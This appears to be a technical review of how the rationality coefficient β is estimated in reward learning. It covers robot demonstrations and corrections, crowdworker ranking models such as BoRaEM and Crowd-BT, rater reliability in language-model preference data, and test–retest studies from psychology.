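1. For each hypothesis, compute Q and V by applying the two equations above repeatedly until the values settle.
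2. For each demonstration, multiply together the probabilities of the person's actions under that hypothesis.
3. Multiply the result by the hypothesis's current probability, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1.
4. After the last demonstration, average the weights and the temperatures over the hypotheses, in proportion to their probabilities.

The weights in each vector sum to 1, which fixes the scale. Five possible values per weight gave 3,124 vectors. Combining them all with six temperatures from 0.01 to 10 would have been slow, so the researchers drew 5 to 20 vectors at random for each run.

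The second method searches a fine grid instead of a short list. It starts from random weights and a random temperature, proposes a neighbouring point, recalculates Q and V, and moves there with a probability that depends on how well the new point explains the demonstrations compared with the current one. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues call this method optimisation-based, although its estimates are averages over the points visited.

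The search only partly fixes the scale of the reward. Each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and their sum has only an upper limit. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 with a temperature of 1 give the same choices as weights of 0.4 and 0.6 with a temperature of 2, so the data can't distinguish between them. The prior can, because it is a normal distribution over the temperature with a mean of about 5. The reward for reaching the target would fix the scale if it had a constant size, but the paper's reward formula doesn't include it. The accuracy of the estimated temperatures therefore depends on the prior and the limits on the weights as well as on the demonstrations.

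### Simulation results

The researchers ran the list method 300 times, with 20 demonstrations per run. They compared joint inference with estimating only the temperature while assuming the wrong weights, and with estimating only the weights while assuming the wrong temperature. Joint inference recovered both quantities more accurately. They measured regret as the average difference in state values under the true and inferred weights, and it was about 100 times as large when the assumed temperature was wrong.

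That comparison is biased toward joint inference. Its list of hypotheses always contained the true one, while the researchers deliberately took the wrong temperature from a different expertise group, such as using a novice's value for an expert. A sensible default temperature might have done much better. When the researchers left the true hypothesis off the list, the average error in the temperature tripled and regret rose about sixfold.

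About five demonstrations were enough to place a simulated person in the right expertise group, and about 15 were enough to estimate their weights well. Within the least expert group, the method couldn't distinguish a temperature of 5 from one of 10 after 20 demonstrations, because both produce nearly random movement. The estimates improved with 40 demonstrations.

In 100 cases where the true hypothesis was missing from the list, the list method's error in the temperature after 40 demonstrations was about 1.5 times that of the search method, and its regret was about 2.5 times as high. The two methods inferred weights almost equally close to the true ones, with cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.90. The list method was about four times as fast as the search method.

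### The test on six users

The human data came from an earlier experiment. Eight users received the floor plan of a simulated warehouse and drew roads, each with a direction of travel, and areas the robot should not enter. They then steered the robot to a target. One recording was missing and another had gaps, which left one trajectory from each of six people.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues reduced each recording to one position per second, because most users gave commands at about that rate. With so little data, they used the list method. They combined 19 weight vectors with five temperatures (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) to make 95 hypotheses, and updated the probabilities after every action. The table adds the inverse of each temperature, which approximates β as used here.

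| User | Temperature | Approximate β | Weights: short path, restricted areas, roads | Steps taken | Wrong-way moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 148 | 3 |
| 02 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 15 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 | 168 | 36 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 162 | 23 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 15 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 176 | 40 |

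These coefficients are fitted to real people, which the known-reward studies don't provide, but they are coarse. Five of the six temperatures lie almost exactly on the candidate values of 0.3 and 1, so each mainly reflects which candidate was selected, and neighbouring candidates differ by a factor of about three. The coefficients' units also depend on the weights summing to 1. For user 06, rescaling the weight vector to length 1 instead would lower β from 3.3 to about 2.4.

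User 07 shows an ambiguity that is harder to resolve than scale, because a single trajectory wasn't enough to tell whether the deviations from the roads were mistakes. This person's route was almost as short as user 02's, with the same number of wrong-way moves, yet the estimated β is only a third as large. The posterior had two peaks, one where user 07 was skilled and didn't care about roads, and another where user 07 was unskilled and didn't care about restricted areas. The averages in the table are consistent with about 80% of the probability being on the second explanation.

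Nobody knew the users' true preferences, so the researchers compared the β estimates with path lengths and rule violations. People with long routes and many violations generally got a low β, but this is a weak check because the estimates came from those same routes. The researchers also computed the best route for each person's inferred weights. For user 08, that route took 110 steps instead of 176 and had no wrong-way moves, so it looks like what the person was trying to do, with fewer mistakes.

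The result for user 01 is less convincing. This person spent 86 of 148 steps on roads they had drawn themselves, while the best route under their inferred weights used none of them. User 08's inferred weight on restricted areas is zero, although they had drawn those areas and never entered them. Either some of these inferred preferences are wrong, or the route gave the person no chance to show them.

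### Physical corrections

Bobu and colleagues estimated β from people pushing a seven-joint robot arm. In their model, the person trades off the features of the new trajectory against an effort penalty of λ‖u‖², where u is the torque from the push. Estimating β and the feature weights together was too slow for a robot that has to respond at once, so they simplified the model by assuming that the person first decides which features the trajectory should have, then looks for a push that will produce them.

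The robot can compute u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features. Since all the pushes under consideration lead to the same features, the unknown weights cancel, leaving an approximate likelihood proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ · [‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²])

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ · [‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²])

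With seven dimensions and λ = 1, a push with a squared magnitude of 10 gives β̂ = 3.5 if 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough. Doubling λ halves the estimate, so its scale depends on the weight given to effort. The estimate also has a narrower meaning than a β for whole trajectories, because someone who pushes efficiently towards an outcome they will later regret still gets a high value.

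Bobu and colleagues use β̂ to decide how much a robot should learn from each push. They first told people which feature to correct and recorded β̂ both when the robot's model included that feature and when it didn't. For each new push, the robot uses these records to estimate the probability that its features can explain the push, and it changes its weights less when that probability is low.

In one example, the person keeps pushing to hold a coffee mug upright, but the only feature in the model is distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot mistakes the pushes for corrections to the distance from the table and starts to oscillate. With an estimated β, it makes much smaller changes and moves smoothly, though it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

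### Low values caused by missing features

The same paper gives the most direct evidence that a low β need not mean the person was careless. For full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues maintain a joint belief over β and the weights on three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They compared three demonstrations of moving a cup. A computer-generated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible led to the right weights and the highest available β. A person's demonstration of the same goal also led to the right weights, but to a somewhat lower β. The third was computer-generated and flawless too, but its goal was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which none of the three features measured. It led to the lowest values of β and left the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights.

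Twelve people also gave demonstrations on the real arm, with instructions about which feature to prioritise. When they avoided the laptop, which the robot's features covered, a single good demonstration gave the right weights and a high β. Pooling all the demonstrations lowered β slightly because some people had performed the task less well.

A missing feature can make the estimate of β much too low. Suppose someone cares about both length and noise and always picks the route they prefer, so their true β is infinite, but the robot measures only length. If one route is 1 unit better on length, and the difference in noise is normally distributed across choices with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the person picks the shorter route 84% of the time. The robot would then estimate β at about 1.7 instead of infinity.

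If the person is careless, the robot should put less weight on what they do. But if a feature is missing, the person may be giving clear instructions that the robot can't represent, and ignoring them would be a mistake. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when every candidate reward has a low β, the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or dismiss the correction and continue. Asking seems safer, since the robot can't tell from β alone whether the person is careless or a feature is missing.

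A high β doesn't prove that the model is complete either. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong features and treat the remaining error as slight noise. More flexible reward models make this more likely, because some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration. The problem shows only when the person has given enough varied input that no single reward fits all of it.

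Inattention is another possible cause. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models people who neglect some features in their first demonstrations. The robot then directs their attention to the features that are still uncertain and collects more demonstrations. The method assumes the same reward for both sets but gives each set its own "rationality vector", which describes how the person's attention varies across features. Fitting a single coefficient to both sets would assign the same noise level to the early, inattentive demonstrations and the later, more careful ones.

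People may also still be learning what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. Their theoretical model keeps β constant and lets the person's estimate of the reward improve over time. A method that assumes a fixed reward estimate would attribute the early exploration to a low β, even if the person always chose carefully given what they knew.

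## Estimating the coefficient from many raters' comparisons

When several people rate the same items, a researcher can compare their coefficients without specifying reward values, assuming the raters share one reward function and differ only in β. Suppose two raters repeatedly compare answers A and B. One picks A 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.20) and the other 70% of the time (log-odds of 0.85). Each rater's log-odds equal their β times the same reward gap. Dividing the first by the second cancels the gap, along with its unknown scale, so the first rater's β is about 2.6 times the second's.

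*Relatively Rational* (2024), a workshop paper on learning from several trainers, uses this point in an algorithm that estimates the trainers' coefficients and the items' rewards together. According to the abstract, the algorithm estimates the ratios "without extra calibration data or assumptions". That the raters share a reward is itself a strong assumption, though researchers can partly test it. If the first rater in the example picks C over D 80% of the time, the second should pick C about 63% of the time. A very different figure would mean that the two raters differ in more than β.

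Few raters answer the same question often enough to reveal such percentages, but an algorithm can combine their answers about different pairs, as long as chains of comparisons link the items. If one group of raters compared only poems and another only recipes, the data would determine the ratios of coefficients within each group but not between the groups. If coefficients can be negative, the overall sign is also ambiguous, so the researcher has to assume that most raters tend to prefer the better item.

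### The BoRaEM algorithm

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit this model to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, uses the Bradley–Terry model with a separate β for each worker:

P(worker s prefers item w to item l) = σ(β_s · (r_w − r_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The model allows β to be negative, for workers who tend to pick the worse item. The rewards and coefficients are hard to estimate together because they multiply each other. BoRaEM uses expectation–maximisation, which replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones. Here each easier problem is quadratic in the rewards when the coefficients are fixed, and quadratic in the coefficients when the rewards are fixed, so both updates have exact solutions:

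1. Set every reward to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, compute η = β_s · (r_w − r_l), the log-odds that the current estimates give to the worker's actual answer, and then a weight κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η). The weight is 1/4 at η = 0 and shrinks as η moves away from zero in either direction.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Workers with β = 0 have no influence, and answers from workers with a negative β count in reverse.
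4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each worker's β.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times. Then shift the rewards so that they average zero, rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjust the coefficients to compensate.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the likelihood no longer improves noticeably.

(The paper's pseudocode puts step 4 before step 3. With every reward at 0, that order would set every β to 0 as well, and the algorithm could never move from there.)

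The update in step 4 is

β = ½ Σ dᵢ / (Σ κᵢ dᵢ² + 1)

where dᵢ is the winner's current reward minus the loser's in the worker's i-th comparison. The 1 in the denominator comes from a normal prior on β with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In the earlier example, someone gets 15 of 20 comparisons right, each with a gap of 1, so the dᵢ add up to 15 − 5 = 10. At β = 0.8, κ is about 0.24, so the first update without the prior gives 5/4.75, or about 1.05. Further updates converge on ln 3, about 1.10, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate from the calibration example. With the prior, the estimate settles at about 0.88. The prior moves everyone's estimate towards 0, the value for someone who clicks at random, and has the most effect for people who have answered few questions.

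Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of updates ends near the best solution for that round, but their theorem assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and coefficients of at most 1. Under those limits, no worker could be right more than 55% of the time. Their experiments rescale the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, far outside that range, so the evidence for BoRaEM is mainly experimental.

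### Crowd-BT's mixture model

Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, describes workers differently. As Shejole and colleagues explain, it gives each worker a mixture weight, written q here to avoid confusion with β:

P(worker prefers w to l) = q · σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − q) · σ(r_l − r_w)

The worker follows a Bradley–Terry curve shared by all workers with probability q, and the reverse of that curve otherwise. A q of 0.5 means the worker clicks at random.

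The two models' predictions differ most on easy questions. A Crowd-BT worker with q = 0.9 and a Boltzmann worker with β = 0.78 both pick the better item about 68% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 10, the Boltzmann worker is right more than 99.9% of the time, while the Crowd-BT worker is wrong one time in ten. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes misread the instructions or click the wrong side, while a rater-specific β suits people who find close calls hard. The carelessness rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which assumes 10% of answers are random, is equivalent to Crowd-BT with q = 0.95 for everyone.

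In Crowd-BT, workers also can't do better than the shared curve, which corresponds to q = 1. If each worker has their own β instead, a worker with a β of 3 has a steeper curve than one with a β of 1.

### Results on faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues tested these methods on two crowdsourced datasets. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons among 9,150 photographs of faces, choosing the older person each time. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of reading difficulty among 472 passages. The researchers checked how often each method's ranking put two items in the right order, according to the people's actual ages or the passages' standardised reading levels. The methods they tested included HBTL, which uses the same choice formula as BoRaEM but fits it by gradient descent, and HTCV, which replaces the logistic curve with a Gaussian one.

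| Method | What varies between workers | Face age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Nothing | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BoRaEM | β | 79.21% | 69.59% |
| HBTL | β | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| HTCV | β, with a normal curve | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Crowd-BT | Mixture weight | 79.17% | 70.02% |

A separate β for each worker corrects the order of about one pair in 500 on the faces and about one in 65 on the passages, where Crowd-BT does slightly better. The paper gives no margins of error for these accuracies, so the differences of a few hundredths of a point between the methods with a worker term mean little. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over HBTL is speed. It took 7 seconds on the face data, while HBTL took 83.

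The gain on faces is tiny partly because the creators of the face-age dataset had already removed workers who did badly on test pairs with large age differences. The original study of the reading data doesn't mention any such filtering. Each face appears in about 55 comparisons and each passage in about 50, so the amount of data per item doesn't explain the difference. Workers in the reading study answered only about 19 questions each, compared with 61 for the faces, which should have made their coefficients harder to estimate. The gain was still larger for the reading data, which suggests that reliability varied more among those workers, although the tasks also differ.

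No worker term can correct mistakes that everyone makes. If a 50-year-old looks 35 in a photograph, careful workers will agree on the wrong answer, so the model will assign them a high β.

### Spammers and ordinary variation

The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data. In separate conditions, the spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or deliberately gave wrong answers, and a fourth condition mixed all three types in equal numbers. They increased the spammers' share from zero to 44.4% of all workers, with each spammer answering about as many questions as a real worker. The methods with a worker-specific β held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost a lot of accuracy.

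A short calculation shows why spammers matter so much more than ordinary variation. For closely matched items, the information in an answer is proportional to β². Counting everyone's answers equally preserves a fraction of the information that ideal weighting would extract:

(average β)² / average of β²

If the standard deviation of β is half its average, the fraction is 80%. Ignoring the differences between workers is then no worse than discarding a fifth of the comparisons, and with 50 comparisons per item the ranking may barely change. But if 44.4% of workers click at random and the rest share one positive β, the fraction falls to 56%. If those 44.4% instead have the opposite β, it falls to about 1%, because their answers cancel almost all the other workers' answers. If we know which workers they are, we can reverse their answers and lose nothing.

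The small gains on real data are therefore compatible with a wide spread of coefficients, as long as few are near or below zero. The spammer experiment shows that the model can identify people who click at random or answer backwards, but it does not estimate how much real workers differ.

In simulations with 500 workers, 100 items and no adversaries, however, methods without rater-specific coefficients did better when comparisons were scarce. The smallest dataset had 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, which is too few to estimate a coefficient for each person.

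The algorithm fits a coefficient for every worker, but Shejole and colleagues don't publish the distribution of these coefficients for either real dataset. A histogram wouldn't directly show how much β varies between workers, because sampling error widens the spread of the estimates and the prior narrows it. If every worker had a true β of 1 and answered 19 questions, each with a gap of 1, sampling error alone would give the unregularised estimates a standard deviation of about 0.5. With 61 questions it would be about 0.3. To estimate the real spread, researchers would have to model both effects, for instance by fitting the mean and variance of β across workers along with the individual values.

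### Converting agreement rates into β

People who compare answers from language models usually have no reference answer comparable to a person's age, so the available evidence is often how much they agree. Suppose two raters independently pick the better answer with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the probability p of a correct answer is about 0.84, and the log-odds are 1.65. β times the reward gap is therefore 1.65, provided that both raters have the same β and every pair has the same gap.

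The conversion is misleading because real pairs have different gaps. Suppose 46% of pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other 54% are toss-ups. Raters agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the toss-ups, so the agreement rate is again 73%. But the average rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, not the 84% the formula gives, and β times the gap is far from 1.65 for every pair. Whenever raters are equally reliable but difficulty varies, the formula overstates their average accuracy.

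Differences between raters cause another error. Suppose all the gaps are equal, but half of a large pool of raters are right 99% of the time and the other half 69% of the time. Two raters drawn at random agree about 73% of the time, and from this the formula gives the correct average accuracy of 84%. But β times the gap is 4.6 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. The average is 2.7, well above the formula's 1.65.

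Raters may not make independent errors either. If they all favour longer answers regardless of quality, they will agree more often and the implied β will be too high. It will be too low if they want different things, because they will then agree less often.

Fitting a single Bradley–Terry curve to everyone's answers doesn't avoid these problems. Suppose half the answers come from raters with β = 0.5 and half from raters with β = 5, and that A's reward is one unit higher than B's, and B's is one unit higher than C's. The pooled data favour A over B 81% of the time, and B over C equally often. A single curve fitted to those two pairs predicts that A beats C 95% of the time, but the true figure is 87%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no curve fits exactly, training finds the closest one on average,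 weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The reward gaps a pooled model learns therefore depend partly on which pairs the researchers chose to show.

### Reliability estimates from language-model data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give some of the few published figures on how much individual raters differ. They assume each pair of answers has a hidden true label: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. For each rater, the method estimates a three-by-three table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label when each label is true. It alternates between inferring the true labels from the raters' tables and updating the tables from those labels. A rater's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly, so someone who guesses at random scores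 about 0.33.

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, identifies its 227 raters. Their average reliability was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to the raters having labelled very few pairs. Some of the apparent spread in reliability is therefore sampling error, as it would be if β were estimated for each rater.

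In HelpSteer2, a second dataset with 11,824 comparisons, reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. The dataset doesn't include rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each of six annotation positions in the record (first, second and so on) as if it were a person. If each position contains answers from many people, averaging could hide most of the differences between individuals.

None of these scores converts directly into β. A rater who calls a pair a tie when one answer is slightly better counts as wrong, and the model gives a rater the same chance of error on every pair with the same true label, however large the reward gap. Someone who receives mostly close comparisons can look less reliable than an equally careful person who receives easy ones. Huang and colleagues' claim that their method doesn't unfairly penalise people who label ambiguous pairs is only partly true, because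 uncertainty about the true label reduces the penalty but doesn't always remove it.

Using the reliability estimates in training helped one model but not another. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the answers people preferred. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 43.7% when they used ordinary averaging of the raters and 46.6% when they used reliability estimates and gave extra weight to pairs that reliable raters agreed about. The same change lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78.2% to 77.1%.

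It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from distinguishing between raters. The new method classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging, and excluded them from training. A single error table for all raters might also have removed many doubtful pairs, but the study didn't test one.

### Reliability that depends on context

A single coefficient for each person may still be too coarse. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the same rater can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. A programmer may judge code well and medical advice badly. This variation would matter to a system that chooses which rater to ask.

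Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make β a function of context, such as a rater's age or other background information:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x)

Here x is the context, ψ₀ and ψ are functions the researcher chooses in advance, and the algorithm learns the weights γ. It alternates between small adjustments to the reward and to γ. If ψ₀ = 1 and ψ is a single feature equal to 1 for experts and 0 for non-experts, a γ of 0.5 gives non-experts a β of 1 and experts a β of 1.5.

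The fixed part, ψ₀, sets the scale as long as the learned part can't reproduce it. If ψ also contained a constant, γ could rescale the whole function and the scale would be ambiguous again. In the example, β = 1 for non-experts is therefore a choice of units, and the finding is that experts' coefficients are 1.5 times as large as theirs.

Pooling raters by background reduces the number of coefficients to estimate, which helps when each rater has answered only a few questions. It also makes the results more sensitive to the assumption that all raters share the same reward. If older raters consistently prefer more formal answers and most of the data come from younger raters, the model can only represent the difference as lower reliability among older raters.

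### Consistent raters with different preferences

The same problem affects individual coefficients. Suppose a rater never makes a mistake about what they want, but agrees with the shared reward on only 75% of pairs, and the two options in every pair differ in reward by 1. The fitted β is 1.10, the same as for a rater who shares everyone's preferences and errs a quarter of the time. If a rater wants the opposite of what most raters want, the fitted β is negative, and a method such as BoRaEM will count their answers in reverse. A rater-specific β under a shared reward therefore measures how well a rater follows the consensus, which is the same as reliability only if the rater shares the consensus preferences.

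Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some raters have no preference to measure. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about and often gave a different answer when asked again. Other raters form a preference on the spot, depending on what the wording brings to mind. Others answer consistently but interpret the question differently, so one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

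In an analysis of two datasets, inconsistent answers were also biased in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Lowering β can only move a choice between two options towards an even split, so it can't represent careless raters who lean towards one answer.

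Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. One check they propose is to repeat questions in a later session. Someone with stable but unusual preferences will usually give the same answer again, while someone who was guessing will often change it, even if the two had the same β under the shared reward.

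## Repeated measurements in psychology and economics

If β is a lasting trait, fitting it to the same person a month later should give a similar value. Reward-learning researchers have rarely checked this. Psychologists have, because some hope to diagnose mental illness from fitted parameters, which would only work if the parameters were stable. Economists have fitted the same coefficient to players in games and to consumers, usually under the names "precision" and "scale". In both fields, two fitted values can differ because the rewards were in different units, because the estimates are noisy, or because people really were more consistent on one occasion than the other.

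### β and the learning rate

Most of the psychological data come from bandit tasks, named after slot machines, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay off with unknown probabilities. Participants have to find out by trial and error which option is better. The reward in the choice formula is therefore the participant's current estimate of an option's payoff, Q, rather than the true payoff. A common model updates the estimate after each outcome r:

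Q ← Q + α · (r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate.

The learning rate α and the rationality coefficient β are hard to estimate separately. Suppose two options both start at Q = 0, and the first one chosen gives a reward of 1. Its estimated value rises to α, so the log-odds of choosing it again are β · α. Someone with α = 0.2 and β = 5 repeats the choice 73% of the time, and so does someone with α = 0.5 and β = 2. After ten rewards in a row, the first person would repeat it 99% of the time and the second 88%, so we can tell them apart with enough data. In a short task, though, underestimating α tends to go with overestimating β. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, note that negative correlations between the two are common.

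Some models multiply each outcome by a "reward sensitivity" instead of using β. If the estimates start at zero, doubling every outcome doubles every Q, so reward sensitivity has the same effect on choices as β.

### Retests after days or weeks

For *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) recruited people online to do one of two tasks twice, five weeks apart. The bandit task had 160 choices between pairs of pictures, and the better picture gave the better outcome 70% or 80% of the time. The reversal task had 250 choices between a circle and a square, and the better shape kept changing without warning. After dropouts and exclusions, 69 people remained for the bandit task and 47 for the reversal task.

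Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, tested 90 people every week for 12 weeks. Three of their seven tasks yield a β or a close equivalent: a bandit task, choices between lotteries, and choices between a small sum now and a larger sum later.

The table gives the reliability of β in both studies. A value of 1 means that the differences between people are exactly the same at every session, and 0 means that the differences at one session do not predict those at the next. The intervals for the first study are approximations based on the correlations and sample sizes.

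| Study | Task | People | Fitting method | Reliability of β (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaaf and colleagues | Bandit | 69 | Maximum likelihood | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Bandit | 69 | Hierarchical | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.59) |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal | 47 | Maximum likelihood | 0.01 (−0.28 to 0.30) |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Reversal | 47 | Hierarchical | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.76) |
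| Schurr and colleagues | Bandit | 66 | Hierarchical, by person | 0.49 |
| Schurr and colleagues | Lotteries | 47 | Hierarchical, by person | 0.90 |
| Schurr and colleagues | Delayed rewards | 67 | Hierarchical, by person | 0.91 |

Other bandit studies give similar figures. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* retested 47 people on a four-armed bandit and reports reliabilities of 0.52 (0.26 to 0.70) for reward sensitivity and 0.45 (0.20 to 0.65) for punishment sensitivity. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* had people play many short runs of a learning game and reports a reliability of 0.34 for reward sensitivity. For comparison, the personality scales that Schaaf and colleagues gave their participants had reliabilities between 0.68 and 0.93, and a ten-item reasoning test had a reliability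 of 0.60.

### Why the fitting method matters

Maximum likelihood fits each person separately, so a few lucky or unlucky choices can produce an extreme β. Hierarchical fitting estimates the group's distribution of β and each person's value together, and pulls individual estimates towards the group average. This improves the correlation between sessions because the least certain estimates are pulled furthest, and because the group's data make implausible combinations of α and β less likely. Pulling every estimate in by the same proportion would leave the correlation unchanged.

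The reliability coefficient also depends on how the model groups sessions. Schurr and colleagues' main model treats a person's 12 sessions as draws from that person's own distribution, so it pulls the estimates from a noisy session towards those from the same person's other sessions, which raises the coefficient. When they refitted the data as though every session came from a different person, the reliability of most of the study's 19 parameters fell below 0.5. The values of 0.90 and 0.91 are therefore not directly comparable with the others in the table.

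Another method estimates the correlation between sessions within the model instead of correlating the finished estimates. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them after two weeks. Average reliability across all parameters, including some unrelated to β, was 0.43 from the finished estimates and 0.64 from the joint model. The 0.64 describes how stable the underlying parameters are, while the 0.43 is closer to the reliability a robot would get if it fitted β in one session and used that value in the next. Joint estimation doesn't always give a higher figure. For β in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit task, it gave 0.44, compared with 0.46 from separate fits of the same model.

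### Noise or real change

Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 people with fixed parameters for each task to find out how much of the instability came from noisy estimation. With hierarchical fitting, the reliability of β for these simulated people was 0.81 in the bandit task and 0.90 in the reversal task. Dividing the reliabilities from the real data by these values suggests that the correlation between a person's underlying β on the two dates was about 0.5 in the bandit task and 0.7 in the reversal task. This calculation assumes that the learning model is right. Schaaf and colleagues think some people may have stopped learning halfway through a session and stuck with one picture, in which case a change of strategy could look like a change in β.

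The exclusion rules probably lowered the reliability estimates from real data somewhat. Schaaf and colleagues dropped anyone whose accuracy fell below 55%, which removes many of the people with the lowest β. Reliability measures lasting differences between people relative to other variation, so a group with a narrower range of β gives a lower value even if each person is just as stable.

If the correlation between sessions is below 0.5, a person's first β estimate predicts their second less accurately than the group average does, assuming the estimates have the same mean and spread in both sessions. With a correlation of r, predicting each person's second estimate from their first unadjusted gives an average squared error of 2(1 − r) times the variance between people, while predicting the group average for everyone gives an error equal to that variance. At r = 0.41, the error from using the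 first estimate is 1.18 times the variance. The best linear prediction starts from the group average and moves 41% of the way to the person's first estimate, which lowers the error to 0.83 times the variance.

Ghosal and colleagues used their fitted values within the same session, where the values should be more stable than over five weeks. A household robot that estimates its owner's coefficient once and uses it for a month would be relying on it over an interval much closer to those in the retest studies.

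### Practice, mood and age

Most of these reliability coefficients don't detect changes that everyone shares. If everybody's β tripled between sessions, people would keep their ranking and the correlation could still be 1, but a robot using the old values would underestimate every person's β.

*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports repeated sessions of a task in which people learn when to press a key and when to hold back. Their sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, and then levelled off. The learning rate for rewards fell over the same period, so part of the increase may come from the trade-off between sensitivity and learning rate.

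Schurr and colleagues found that practice raised β for lotteries and for delayed rewards, and raised the weight on value in their bandit task. These effects persisted when they excluded the first session, so initial confusion about the instructions doesn't explain them. The result for delayed rewards is especially relevant to reward inference, because nobody can say whether $10 today or $15 next month is the correct answer. Participants followed their own preferences more consistently, but those preferences also changed, as people became more willing to wait and to take risks. A system that attributed all of the change to either β or the reward would be wrong.

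Mood had weaker and less regular effects. On days when people felt better than usual, their choices about delayed rewards were more random, but they made fewer random responses in the go/no-go task. These data give little support for designing a robot to lower β whenever its user seems unhappy.

Age has a clearer effect. Eckstein and colleagues tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 and found that choices became less noisy from childhood onwards, though the improvement tapered off in early adulthood. The pattern did not differ significantly between their three tasks. A default β fitted to adults would therefore probably be too high for children.

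### The same people on different tasks

Eckstein and colleagues' participants did all three tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct choice brought a reward 70% of the time. In the box task, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box switched sides at unpredictable intervals. In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

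The average of 1/β was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, corresponding to β values of about 10.5 and 3.0. The button task used a rate of random responding instead, so its absolute values aren't comparable. The difference between tasks was larger than the differences between people within a task. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the box task called for more exploration because the correct box kept switching. If so, some of the choices modeled as noise were sensible checks on whether the coin had moved.

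The learning rates further complicate the comparison. The average learning rate from rewards (α) was 0.22 for butterflies and 0.77 for boxes, so β · α is about 2.3 in both tasks. If a reward counts as 1 and estimates start at zero, a first reward would move a typical participant's log-odds by about 2.3 in either task. These are products of averages, and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that β can differ by a factor of three and a half even when people respond equally strongly to a single reward.

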